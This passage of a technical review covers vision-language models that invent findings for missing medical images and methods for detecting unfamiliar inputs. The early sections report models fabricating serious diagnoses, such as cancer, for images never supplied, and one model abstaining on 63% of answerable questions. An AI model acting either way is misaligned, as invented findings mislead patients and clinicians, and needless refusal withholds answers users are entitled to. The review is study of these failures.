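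Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, without supplying any images. The invented findings leaned towards serious disease, with heart attacks, melanoma and carcinoma among the most common answers. Each prompt falsely stated that an image was attached, so the test measures what happens when an upload fails and the surrounding software doesn't notice, which could lead to a patient receiving a cancer diagnosis from a skin photograph that never arrived.

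Benchmark scores do not reveal the problem. On MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 multiple-choice questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 got 456 (44%) right without any images and 61.5% right with them. When Asadi and colleagues told the model that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell in most categories. They infer that models work in two different modes. This is possible, but they compared the modes in only one model, and the new instruction also asked for a written reason, which could have affected the answers.

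How often models invent image content depends heavily on the type of question. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), several models answered "no" to every yes-or-no question once the image was removed, which gave them 50% accuracy. Answering "no" is still a claim about an image they never received, even though it doesn't invent an object. Such a claim is dangerous when the question is whether a bone is broken.

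*OneScene-Bench* (2026) counted how often models explicitly refused to answer questions about an image when none was provided. Three recent open models, Qwen3-VL-32B, InternVL3.5-38B and LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B, never refused. Gemma-4-31B refused 293 of 300 questions about spatial relations but only 21 of 700 counting questions. It could apparently detect that an image was missing, but it usually still gave a number when asked to count.

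Models can behave similarly when an image is present but useless. In *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026), the medical model MedGemma still gave an answer for 65% of retinal photographs at the noise level the study set as the breaking point, but for only 16% at the corresponding level of blur.

### Training models to decline

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) traces mirages to how developers train these models. The best model that ignores the image has a higher training loss than the best model that uses it, by exactly I(A; V | Q), the information that the image V adds about the answer A once the question Q is known.

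That difference can be small. If 95% of the training answers to a question are "yes", the entropy of the answer is 0.29 bits, so the image can't add more information than that. Training then does little to make the model use the image. Ordinary training data also contains no blank or mismatched images, so the loss doesn't depend on how the model responds to them.

The proposed remedy has two stages. The first trains the model to match a question with its correct image rather than with others. The second presents each training question four times: with the correct image, a blank image, a wrong image from the same field, and an image from a different field. It trains the model to decline to answer in the last three cases.

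Ahmed and colleagues applied this training to ten models with downloadable weights, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, and repeated it with different random seeds for some of them. They tested the models on 1,000 new questions from ten fields, each with the same four kinds of image. The models gave mirage answers to 45 to 88% of the invalid inputs before training and 3 to 18% afterwards. On MMStar, a separate benchmark, the rate fell from 38% to 5%.

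Blank images no longer caused any mirages. Most of the remaining errors involved wrong images from the same field, such as a different chest X-ray. People also found these hard. Two annotators disagreed on 46 of 140 such cases, compared with 13 of 140 for blank images.

However, the models also decline some valid images. Across four training runs of one model that differed only in the random seed, the share of valid images declined ranged from 3.5% to 25%. A hospital could accept the lower rate more easily than the higher one, so a developer using this method would have to measure the rate for each trained model.

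Most of the improvement seems to come from the examples of invalid images. Training on refusals in general did not have the same effect. When Ahmed and colleagues trained a model with only the contrast loss from their theory, mirages stayed near the original level. As is common in machine learning, the models learned to decline the kinds of input they were trained to decline, and kinds left out of the training set could still cause problems.

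### Newer commercial models

Newer models are not reliably better at this. Asadi and colleagues found that the latest version of a model sometimes had a higher mirage rate than its predecessors. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) measured the correlation between a model declining a question and the question being unanswerable, where 1 is perfect judgement and 0 is chance. Working alone, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.43 at best and GPT-5 reached 0.33. The estimate for human experts was about 0.83.

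Warning a model to be careful can make it much more likely to decline flawed instructions. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested robot-control models on instructions that were, for example, physically impossible or contradictory. GPT 5.4 Mini declined about 12% of them by default and 82% when the prompt included such a warning. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 went from 19% to 92%. These averages cover only flawed instructions, so a model that refused every request would score 100%.

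*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) shows the danger of looking only at refusals. It tested eight models, including several of the newest, on text questions about Arctic science and replaced the correct option with a wrong one, as in Miyai and colleagues' missing-answer test. Every model abstained more often after the change, but the average increase was only about 5 percentage points. The increase was statistically significant for two models, Claude Fable 5.1 (10.8 points) and OpenAI's Astra (11.1 points).

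Astra also abstained on 63% of the questions that did have a correct option, while ChatGPT 5.6 Sol abstained on 0.2% of them. If half the questions in a set had no correct option, a question Astra abstained on would have only about a 54% chance of being one of that half. The test involved no images, so it doesn't show how often Astra or Fable 5.1 would describe a missing X-ray.

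## Detecting a single unfamiliar input

How often a model declines to answer depends on its training and prompt, so a developer has no simple way to make it refuse fewer ordinary inputs. An OOD detector gives more control, because the developer can adjust its threshold without changing the model.

### From a trained network to a threshold

The last hidden layer of a classifier turns each input into a list of numbers called features (512 of them in one common network). The final layer combines the features into one raw score per class. A post-hoc detector uses the features or raw scores of a trained network to calculate how familiar the input is. Disagreement among an ensemble of models, or an estimate of the input's probability density, can also indicate familiarity, but most post-hoc detectors need only one ordinary classifier.

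Setting the threshold takes only familiar data:

1. The developer sets aside some familiar inputs, say 2,000 chest films that played no part in training.
2. The detector computes a familiarity score for each film.
3. The developer sorts the scores and takes the 100th lowest as the threshold.
4. In use, the detector flags any input that scores below it.

About 5% of further films like those 2,000, give or take a percentage point, will fall below the threshold and cause false alarms. The developer doesn't need to guess what unfamiliar inputs will look like. But the procedure doesn't show how many of them the detector will miss, and the 5% rate no longer holds if the hospital buys a new X-ray machine that changes the scores of ordinary films.

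Researchers usually report the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector accepts at this threshold, which is its miss rate at 5% false alarms. Most papers call this rate FPR95 because they count an accepted input as a positive.

### Softmax confidence and the energy score

The simplest score is the classifier's own confidence, which researchers call the maximum softmax probability:

S(x) = max over k of exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

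where z₁ … z_K are the raw scores. The detector flags an input if S(x) is low. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested this on images, text and speech. Their classifier for handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, which is absurd as a probability. But it usually gave real digits even more, so the score still separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 0.90. A confidence can therefore be badly wrong as a probability and still be useful for ranking inputs.

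The method worked less well when the unfamiliar inputs resembled the familiar ones. With a program trained on the *Wall Street Journal* to label parts of speech, the AUROC was 0.80 for detecting tweets but 0.61 for detecting blogs, whose style is closer to a newspaper's.

As the first section showed, softmax confidence depends only on the differences between raw scores, so it can't separate strong support for a class from weak support. Suppose a classifier with three classes gives one input the scores 10, 2 and 1, and another input the scores 2, −6 and −7. In both cases, the top score leads the others by 8 and 9, so the confidence is the same:

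1 / (1 + e⁻⁸ + e⁻⁹) = 99.95%

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that also reflects how high the raw scores are. They define the energy of an input as

E(x) = −log Σ exp(z_k)

and flag inputs with high energy. The log-sum-exp, which is −E(x), is about 10.0 for the first input and 2.0 for the second, so a threshold anywhere between them tells the two apart. The logarithm of the softmax confidence equals the top raw score minus the log-sum-exp. This subtraction removes the overall level of the scores, which is the part that differs between the two inputs.

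Liu and colleagues compared softmax confidence with energy scores on a network trained on CIFAR-10, using six other image collections as unfamiliar inputs. The average miss rate was 51% with softmax confidence and 33% with energy. But the AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and on a collection of textures it fell even though the miss rate improved. A detector can improve at one threshold and get worse at others, so a developer should look at the error rates near the threshold the system will use.

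According to Liu and colleagues, energy is aligned with the probability density of the inputs, because training pushes it down for the training examples. The ordinary training loss doesn't guarantee this alignment, because it depends only on the softmax probabilities, which don't change when the same number is added to every raw score. Training therefore doesn't directly control the level that the energy score measures.

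The score can also fail on inputs far from the training data. The knee film in the previous section had raw scores of 1, 4 and 0.5, which give a log-sum-exp of 4.1. If chest films usually reach 7 or more, the detector will flag the knee film. If a format error doubles the raw scores, the log-sum-exp rises to 8.0 and the film passes as an ordinary chest film.

### Distances between features

Other detectors measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training examples. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, did this with the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much each feature normally varies. The developer computes the average feature vector μ_c of the training examples in each class c, and one covariance matrix Σ for the spread of the examples around their class averages.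 For a new input with features f(x), the detector finds the smallest value over all classes of

(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

and flags the input if this is large.

Suppose there are only two features, which vary independently with variances of 9 and 1. An input 3 units from the class average along the first feature has a squared distance of 3²/9 = 1, which is quite ordinary. An input 3 units from the average along the second feature has a squared distance of 3²/1 = 9, which is much more unusual.

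On a network trained on CIFAR-10, this distance caught 55% of unfamiliar inputs (photographs of house numbers) at a 5% false alarm rate, compared with 32% for softmax confidence. Lee and colleagues raised this to 96% by slightly adjusting the pixels of every image to make it look more familiar and by combining the distances from several layers of the network.

The Mahalanobis distance assumes that the features of each class form a bell-shaped cloud, and that all the clouds have the same shape. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test on real features and found that they did not follow this pattern. Their alternative makes no assumption about the shape:

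1. The developer runs every training example through the network and divides each feature vector by its length, so that all the vectors have length 1.
2. The detector does the same to a new input and measures its distance to every stored vector.
3. It sorts the distances and takes the k-th smallest as the score. A large value means that the input is unfamiliar.

Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. With k = 1, a single odd training image could make every similar input look familiar. The method must store a vector for each training example, but Sun and colleagues note that modern search software can look through billions of vectors in milliseconds.

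The nearest-neighbour distance had an average miss rate of 29% on five unfamiliar collections, compared with 38% for a plain Mahalanobis distance on the same CIFAR-10 network. But the Mahalanobis distance missed only 9% of house numbers and 84% of photographs of places, while the nearest-neighbour distance missed 28% and 48% respectively. A developer's choice between the two methods would therefore have depended on which of these collections they tested on.

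Both distances depend on what the network learned to represent. If it learned to ignore what makes an input unfamiliar, the input's features will lie among those of ordinary examples.

### Training with example outliers

The developer can also train the network on examples of what to reject. A method called Outlier Exposure trains it on ordinary labelled images and a large set of unrelated images, the outliers. For each outlier, the loss is lowest when the network gives all K classes the same probability, 1/K, so training lowers its softmax confidence on such images.

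Liu and colleagues designed a version for the energy score. It adds two penalties to the usual loss:

(max(0, E(x_in) − m_in))² + (max(0, m_out − E(x_out)))²

The first penalty applies to a familiar image x_in whose energy is above a margin m_in, and the second to an outlier x_out whose energy is below a margin m_out. With margins of −20 and −5, for example, an outlier with an energy of −8 would add a penalty of 9, while one at −3 would add nothing. The training therefore separates the energies of the two groups and sets their overall level, which ordinary training does not constrain.

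Liu and colleagues took the outliers from a huge collection of small web images, after removing everything that appears in CIFAR. The average miss rates at 5% false alarms were as follows.

| Score | CIFAR-10, no outliers | CIFAR-10, with outliers | CIFAR-100, no outliers | CIFAR-100, with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 51% | 9% | 80% | 58% |
| Energy | 33% | 3% | 74% | 48% |

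Accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed. The gains were large on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of 10, about half of the unfamiliar images still went undetected. Liu and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis distance, without any outlier training, missed 54% of unfamiliar images on CIFAR-100, fewer than Outlier Exposure missed.

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) objects that no training set can include every possible outlier, an objection that also applied to the "other" class in the previous section. The results on CIFAR-10 show that a training set doesn't have to include them all, since the test images came from different collections than the training outliers. How well this holds in operation presumably depends on how closely the training outliers resemble the inputs the system receives.

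### Features from large pretrained models

A developer can also use features from a much larger model that another organisation has trained on many millions of images. If that model has learned to represent thousands of animals, its features may distinguish a wolf from a husky even if the developer's own program classifies only dog breeds. The wolf is outside the program's classes but may still be familiar to the network that supplies the features.

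Vision-language models such as CLIP make it possible to describe the classes in words. Their developers train them on images with captions, so that an image and a matching text get similar embeddings. Let h be the embedding of an image and t_c the embedding of the name of class c, both scaled to length 1. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, compare several detectors that all start from the quantity

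a(c) = exp(h·t_c / 0.01)

where h·t_c is the cosine similarity between the two. A detector called MCM applies the softmax to the class names and takes the largest share as its score. Another, NegLabel, adds a list of negative labels, which are names of things outside the program's classes, and scores the image by the share of the total that falls on the real classes.

Suppose a program has two classes, husky and poodle, and a picture of a wolf has a similarity of 0.24 to "husky", 0.20 to "poodle" and 0.27 to "wolf". MCM compares the picture with only the two breeds and gives it a score of 98%. If "wolf" is one of the negative labels, NegLabel gives it about 5%.

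However, NegLabel's negative labels are the dictionary words least similar to the class names, so they may well exclude "wolf", which is very close to "husky". A later method, EOE, uses a language model to generate categories that people might confuse with the real ones.

Large pretrained models have also done well at detecting unfamiliar text. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a study in which Meta's LLaMA language models detected it without further training and improved after training on familiar text.

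Size alone doesn't determine how well a detector recognizes unfamiliar images. In *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), conventional detectors typically did better than vision-language ones on unfamiliar images that resembled ImageNet, apparently because the conventional detectors' networks had trained on all 1.2 million ImageNet photographs.

### OpenOOD and the difference between near and far

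These results come from different networks and test images, which makes them hard to compare. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, tested about 40 methods under common rules and divided the unfamiliar images into near and far. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the near images show other everyday objects, such as bottles and apples, while the far ones show handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes.

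ImageNet's 1,000 classes cover so much that similarity to them is hard to judge, so Zhang and colleagues sorted the collections by how difficult they were for detectors. "Far" here means little more than "easy", so detectors score better on far images partly by definition.

The following AUROCs are for some methods that need no extra training. ASH removes the smaller features and rescales the rest before computing the energy score. The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the input's distance to the training data as a whole, so it depends less on features that all the classes share.

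| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Energy | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| ASH | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.96 |

ASH was the best of these six on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues concluded that no single method was consistently the best. On unfamiliar images that resembled ImageNet's, the newer methods had improved on the 2016 baseline by at most two percentage points.

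Outlier Exposure had a clear advantage on near images. For CIFAR-100 it reached 0.88, compared with about 0.81 for the best method without outliers. On far images it got 0.81, and several methods without outliers did better. *RankOOD* (2025) found the same pattern with another method that uses no outliers. One likely reason is that the outliers in OpenOOD v1.5 were photographs of everyday objects, like the near test images. Zhang and colleagues required that the outliers and test images share no classes. In the first version of OpenOOD the classes had overlapped, so detectors could train on the same kinds of image they were supposed to detect.

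OpenOOD v1.5 also tested detectors on damaged or restyled images of familiar objects, which a detector should accept if the classifier can still identify the object. All the methods had significant difficulty with this, tending to confuse a blurred dog, for example, with a new kind of object, although the two call for different responses.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies confirm that the best detector depends on the data and on the network. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 networks, using eight collections of unfamiliar images. The networks had the same architecture and were all trained on ImageNet, but in different ways. Detection improved with network accuracy up to about 76%, the accuracy of the standard version, and became very slightly worse as accuracy rose further. Many researchers had assumed that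 a more accurate classifier also makes a better detector.

Krumpl and colleagues attribute this to modern training techniques, such as blending two images and their labels, which compress the features and narrow the range of the raw scores, so familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap more. Performance fell more for detectors that rely on the outputs than for those that rely on the geometry of the features. The decline was small on average, but a developer who retrains a model to improve its accuracy still has to test the detector again.

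Researchers also disagree about which scores suit which inputs. *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that simple scores based on a classifier's outputs did fairly well on near images and poorly on far ones, while the Mahalanobis distance struggled with near images. It also found that a combination of several scores beat each individual score on both. *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition* (2025) likewise found that different detectors suit different inputs, with the energy score better suited to near ones. But most detectors did better on its near inputs than on its far ones, so the labels "near" and "far" don't reliably predict difficulty outside the collections that researchers usually test.

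Rozumnyi and colleagues built the hardest recent image test. They started from ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which people had checked when the collection was built. A later project re-examined the labels and left 2,597 images without a class. Their annotators studied each of these using reverse image search and AI-written descriptions. Rozumnyi and colleagues kept the 655 images that clearly showed something outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, such as a small striped fish labelled as an electric ray.

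These images went through the same selection process as the familiar ones, so a detector can't exploit a difference in photographic style. Rozumnyi and colleagues combined 21 detectors with eight classifiers. The best combination missed 64% of the unfamiliar images at a 5% false-alarm rate. It used DINOv3, a very large pretrained network, with a relative Mahalanobis distance on features scaled to length 1. With the older ResNet-50, the best detector missed 80%. When vision-language models were included, no combination missed fewer than 51%.

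Mahalanobis-family distances came first for six of the eight classifiers, a much better result than the 0.55 in OpenOOD v1.5. Their lead was small, though. DINOv3's best detector beat the second best by 2.8 points, but with only 655 images, the margin of error on each miss rate is nearly 4 points.

The test is deliberately harsh, because every image in it had already misled the people who built ImageNet. The training images went through similar checks and probably contain similar mistakes, so some networks may have learned to label such a fish an electric ray. The annotators could not agree on a label for 980 of the 2,597 images.

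Detectors can also fail almost completely outside image classification. *MOOD* (2026) tested them in 264 settings on models that predict material properties. Every detector that used no labelled examples had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance, and the best averaged 0.53. Small classifiers trained with labels averaged only 0.54.

A detector's benchmark score is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work in another system. *SABRE* (2026), a paper on choosing detectors on a limited budget, notes that researchers often assume effectiveness on a benchmark will carry over to deployment. The results for ASH on two ordinary image collections contradict that assumption.

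### Why most alarms are false

Benchmarks also contain far more unfamiliar inputs than most systems receive. In one of Hendrycks and Gimpel's tests, 76% of the images were unfamiliar. Krumpl and colleagues describe the inputs in real use as a mixture in which an unknown share π is unfamiliar. If a detector catches a share d of the unfamiliar inputs and has a false alarm rate of f, the share of its alarms that are real is

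πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

For the example in the first section, where one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar and the detector catches 95% of them with a 5% false alarm rate, this gives 0.00095 / (0.00095 + 0.04995), or 1.9%. If one input in 100 were unfamiliar, 16% of the same detector's alarms would be real. The best classifier and detector in Rozumnyi and colleagues' main comparison caught 36% of unfamiliar inputs at a 5% false alarm rate. At one unfamiliar input in 1,000, about one in 140 of its alarms would be real.

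The developer can move the threshold to get fewer false alarms, but the detector then misses more unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart for the detector to catch 95% of unfamiliar inputs at a 5% false alarm rate. If the developer reduces the false alarm rate to 0.1%, the detector catches only 58%, and 37% of its alarms are real. Setting such a strict threshold accurately also takes more data, because only two of 2,000 familiar films would fall beyond it.

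A detector may be acceptable even if only a small share of its alarms are real, provided each alarm is quick to check. A radiographer, for example, can see in a second that a film shows a knee. A detector with the same share of real alarms would be unusable in a car that brakes at every alarm.

The AUROC doesn't reflect how rare unfamiliar inputs are, so Hendrycks and Gimpel also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots the share of alarms that are real against the share of unfamiliar inputs caught. But this area depends on the proportion of unfamiliar inputs in the test set, so a score from a test with 76% unfamiliar images is a very poor guide to a detector's performance in a hospital where they make up 0.1%.

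### Repeated observations and second sensors

A system that sees the same thing more than once could wait for several alarms before it acts. How much this helps depends on whether the errors are independent.

Let each observation's score have a variance of σ², and let ρ be the correlation between any two of them. The variance of the average of n scores is

σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

If the errors are independent, ρ is zero, and averaging 30 video frames cuts the standard deviation to 18% of its original value. If ρ is 0.5, it falls only to 72%, and adding more frames cannot bring it below 71%.

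Random sensor noise differs from frame to frame, so averaging across frames reduces it. An ordinary lorry with an unusual paint job looks odd in every frame, so 30 frames produce 30 false alarms. In a hospital, rerunning a detector on the same X-ray file gives the same score. A second X-ray might correct a false alarm caused by the patient moving, but a detector that can't recognise a rare disease in the first image will probably miss it in the second.

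Combining several detectors raises the same problem. Balditsyn, Lalanda and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Machine Learning-Based Pervasive Systems*, built a monitor for programs that recognise activities such as walking from a smartphone's motion sensors. It uses three signals:

- how badly a network reconstructs the sensor data from a partly hidden version;
- how far the data's features are from the nearest cluster of training examples;
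- how much the predictions vary over 100 runs with dropout.

Balditsyn and colleagues set each threshold so that 1% of the familiar validation data exceeded it. If any one of the three alarms were enough to flag an input, the combined false alarm rate would be between 1% and 3%, depending on how often the alarms coincide. Combining the signals can catch kinds of unfamiliar data that a single signal misses. But all three signals come from the same motion sensors and depend on the same pretrained network, so they may all miss some of the same inputs.

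A second sensor gives more protection if it fails for different reasons than the first. Suppose two detectors on separate sensors each catch 95% of unfamiliar inputs and raise false alarms on 5% of familiar ones. One input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the system acts only if both detectors raise an alarm. How well the pair performs depends on the correlation between their alarms, assumed here to be the same for familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

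| Correlation | Unfamiliar inputs caught | False alarm rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0.25% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 0.7% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 93% | 2.6% | 3% |
| 1 | 95% | 5% | 2% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 removes more than half the benefit, and at 0.5 the second sensor is hardly worth having for this purpose. Two cameras behind the same windscreen will often raise false alarms together, since rain and low sun affect both. A camera and a radar share fewer causes of false alarms, although heavy rain can disturb both.

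Before relying on two detectors to be independent, developers can run both on familiar inputs and count how often they raise an alarm together. In 10,000 familiar inputs, two independent detectors that each have a 5% false alarm rate would both raise an alarm about 25 times, while a correlation of 0.5 between their alarms would raise that to about 260. The test has to include rain, darkness and other conditions that might affect both sensors at once, because a count made only on clear days would make the detectors look more independent than they are.

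## Whether unfamiliarity can be detected in general

In the comparisons above, the best detector for one set of images was sometimes the worst for another. Better methods might fix this, or it may be impossible for any detector to work on every kind of unfamiliar input. Much of the field relies on an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. Unfamiliar inputs have low probability under the training distribution.
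2. A model can estimate that probability from examples.
3. Low probability is a sign that the system is likely to make an error.
4. So flagging improbable inputs prevents errors.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, cite a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop as an early source of the idea. Few of the detectors in the previous section estimate a probability directly, but several rely on the same reasoning. Liu and colleagues, for instance, defended the energy score by relating it to the density of the inputs. Researchers have since challenged each of the first three steps.

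### Density depends on what the system records

A continuous quantity can take infinitely many values, so any exact value has a probability of zero. Detectors therefore use the probability density, which is the probability per unit of whatever the system records. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that the density changes if the system records the same information in another form. If z = f(x) is an invertible way of re-expressing x, then

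p(z) = p(x) / |f′(x)|

where f′(x) is the rate at which z changes with x. The density falls where f spreads the values apart and rises where f squeezes them together.

Suppose a hospital's patients have lung nodules up to 1 cm across, and the diameter d has a probability density of 2d, so large nodules are more common than small ones. A program could record the diameter, its square (proportional to the nodule's area on the film) or its cube (proportional to the volume). Each number determines the other two, so all three carry the same information.

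| Quantity recorded | Density at 0.2 cm | Density at 0.8 cm | The 5% of nodules with the lowest density |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | 0.4 | 1.6 | Those under 0.22 cm |
| d² | 1 | 1 | None stand out |
| d³ | 3.3 | 0.83 | Those over 0.97 cm |

The share of nodules between any two sizes is the same in every row. But a detector that flags low probability density would flag the smallest nodules if the program recorded diameters and the largest if it recorded volumes.

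Le Lan and Dinh argue that, given unlimited data, a sound method for detecting anomalies should classify an input the same way however it is expressed. Probability density can't meet this standard. They prove that inputs can be re-expressed so that their densities follow almost any chosen ranking. If the inputs have two or more dimensions, re-expressing them can even swap the densities of an ordinary input and an anomalous one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

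People choose file formats, and camera makers tune their sensors and software, for reasons unrelated to anomaly detection, but these choices affect an image's probability density. Le Lan and Dinh construct an image of nearly black pixels with a few white ones. The white pixels have the same density as the black ones, even though they look like the anomalies, because the black pixels are far more numerous but spread over a range of colours 1,000 times as large. A density threshold would flag only pixels of one dark shade of grey.

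One solution is to divide the density p(x) by a second density, b(x), which describes a background of possible foreign inputs. The factor f′(x) cancels in p(x)/b(x), so the ratio doesn't depend on how the system records the input. If all diameters up to 1 cm are equally likely under the background, the ratio is 0.4 for a 0.2 cm nodule and 1.6 for a 0.8 cm one, whether the program records diameters or volumes. But the developer has to guess the background, and one in which all volumes were equally likely would give the smaller nodule the higher ratio.

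The objection also fails for inputs that the training distribution could never produce, because a density of zero stays zero in every format. Le Lan and Dinh assume the density is positive everywhere. Their proofs cover only continuous inputs, although they note that arbitrary choices, such as how to split text into units, similarly affect the probabilities of discrete inputs.

Even when the format is fixed, the true density of ordinary inputs may not be the best score for detecting foreign ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which ordinary inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and foreign inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The true density gives an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far below zero, gives 0.92, because it assigns lower density to larger numbers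 and the foreign inputs tend to be larger. If the foreign inputs were centred on −2 instead, the wrong model would give 0.08. The density of ordinary inputs contains no information about which of these cases to expect.

### Higher likelihood for images the model never saw

Nalisnick and colleagues tested whether models can estimate the density well enough in practice. They trained Glow, a generative model that learns a density for images, on one collection of images. They then measured the density it assigned to unseen images from that collection and to images from a different one. They reported the results in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the density, divided by the number of pixel values. A lower figure means a higher density.

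| Training images | New images of the same kind | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 2.96 | 1.83 (handwritten digits) |

The models, trained on CIFAR-10 images, assigned higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to new CIFAR-10 images. The gap was about 1.07 bits per pixel value, or roughly 3,300 bits across the 3,072 values in an image, so a typical house number got a density about 2^3,300 times as high as a typical CIFAR-10 image. A detector that flagged low-density images as unfamiliar would do worse than random guessing.

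Two other kinds of generative model behaved the same way. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models made almost no difference. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) describes the same problem in diffusion models, a newer type of image generator. It also points out that the result is strange because the images these models generate look like their training data, not like the unfamiliar images to which they assign higher likelihoods.

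### Competing explanations

Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the result to the lower variance of house-number images, which have about the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images but vary less around them. The same effect can occur with single numbers. If the training data follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, foreign inputs with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 tend to lie closer to the peak, so their average log density is higher. Nalisnick and colleagues' derivation for images uses a simplified version of Glow and an approximation they call crude, but its prediction that moving every pixel closer to mid-grey would increase the likelihood of both collections was correct.

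*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) offers a related explanation, that simple images always get the highest likelihoods. The Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 assigned 0.59 bits per dimension to images of a single colour, the simplest of all.

A third explanation is that ordinary inputs needn't lie where the density is highest. In a standard bell-shaped distribution over 3,072 dimensions, the density peaks at the centre, but almost every sample is about 55 units away from it because there is far more volume at that distance. The region containing nearly all the samples is called the typical set. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) therefore tests whether an input's likelihood is close to that of ordinary inputs, so it also flags inputs whose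 likelihood is unusually high.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, reject the typical-set explanation and attribute the failures to estimation error. They argue that even an infinite sample from the distribution behind CIFAR-10 would contain no images of house numbers. The true density of those images would then be zero, and the models have estimated it wrongly.

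The error could be tiny by the usual measures. Suppose a model of CIFAR-10 were perfect except that one in a million of the images it generated was a house number. Anyone inspecting its output would be unlikely to notice, and CIFAR-10 images would lose only a millionth of their density, which is far too little to show up in a test. A Glow model trained only on house numbers uses 2.06 bits per dimension to encode them. The nearly perfect model would need just 20 more bits per image, which adds less than 0.01 bits per dimension. It would therefore still assign house numbers a far higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images, which take 3.46 bits per dimension.

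This calculation shows how a good image generator can be a terrible detector, but not why the errors favour house numbers in particular. Variance and simplicity may explain that, so those two explanations are partly compatible with estimation error.

### Attempts to repair the likelihood

Most repairs change how the detector uses the model's likelihood. The input-complexity method corrects the likelihood for the image's estimated complexity. Le Lan and Dinh treat such corrections as density ratios in which a file compressor implies the background distribution.

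*Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) compares several repairs on a model trained on clothing images. Some of the AUROCs for detecting foreign images were as follows.

| Method | Handwritten digits | House numbers | Scenes | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain likelihood | 0.17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Complexity correction | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
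| Frequency regularisation | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The complexity correction fixed the failure on digits, but it reduced the detection of noise to chance, whereas the plain likelihood had detected noise perfectly. This is probably because noise is very complex, so the correction cancels the low likelihood that made it detectable. The paper's own method, frequency regularisation, avoids this problem, and one competing method not shown here scored at least 0.96 on all eight foreign collections. Repairs can therefore work on several kinds of image at once, but a method that works on eight known collections may still fail on a new one.

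*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) suggests designing tests for each problem, using what the developer knows about the likely outliers. A more accurate density model may not improve detection. Li and colleagues fitted a density to an image classifier's features, then deliberately made the fit worse by simplifying the covariance matrix, and detection improved steadily as they simplified it.

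### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit that applies even if the detector has the exact density. A detector reduces each input to a single score. Except in degenerate cases, some other distribution's inputs get the same scores in the same proportions, and the detector does no better than guessing against that distribution.

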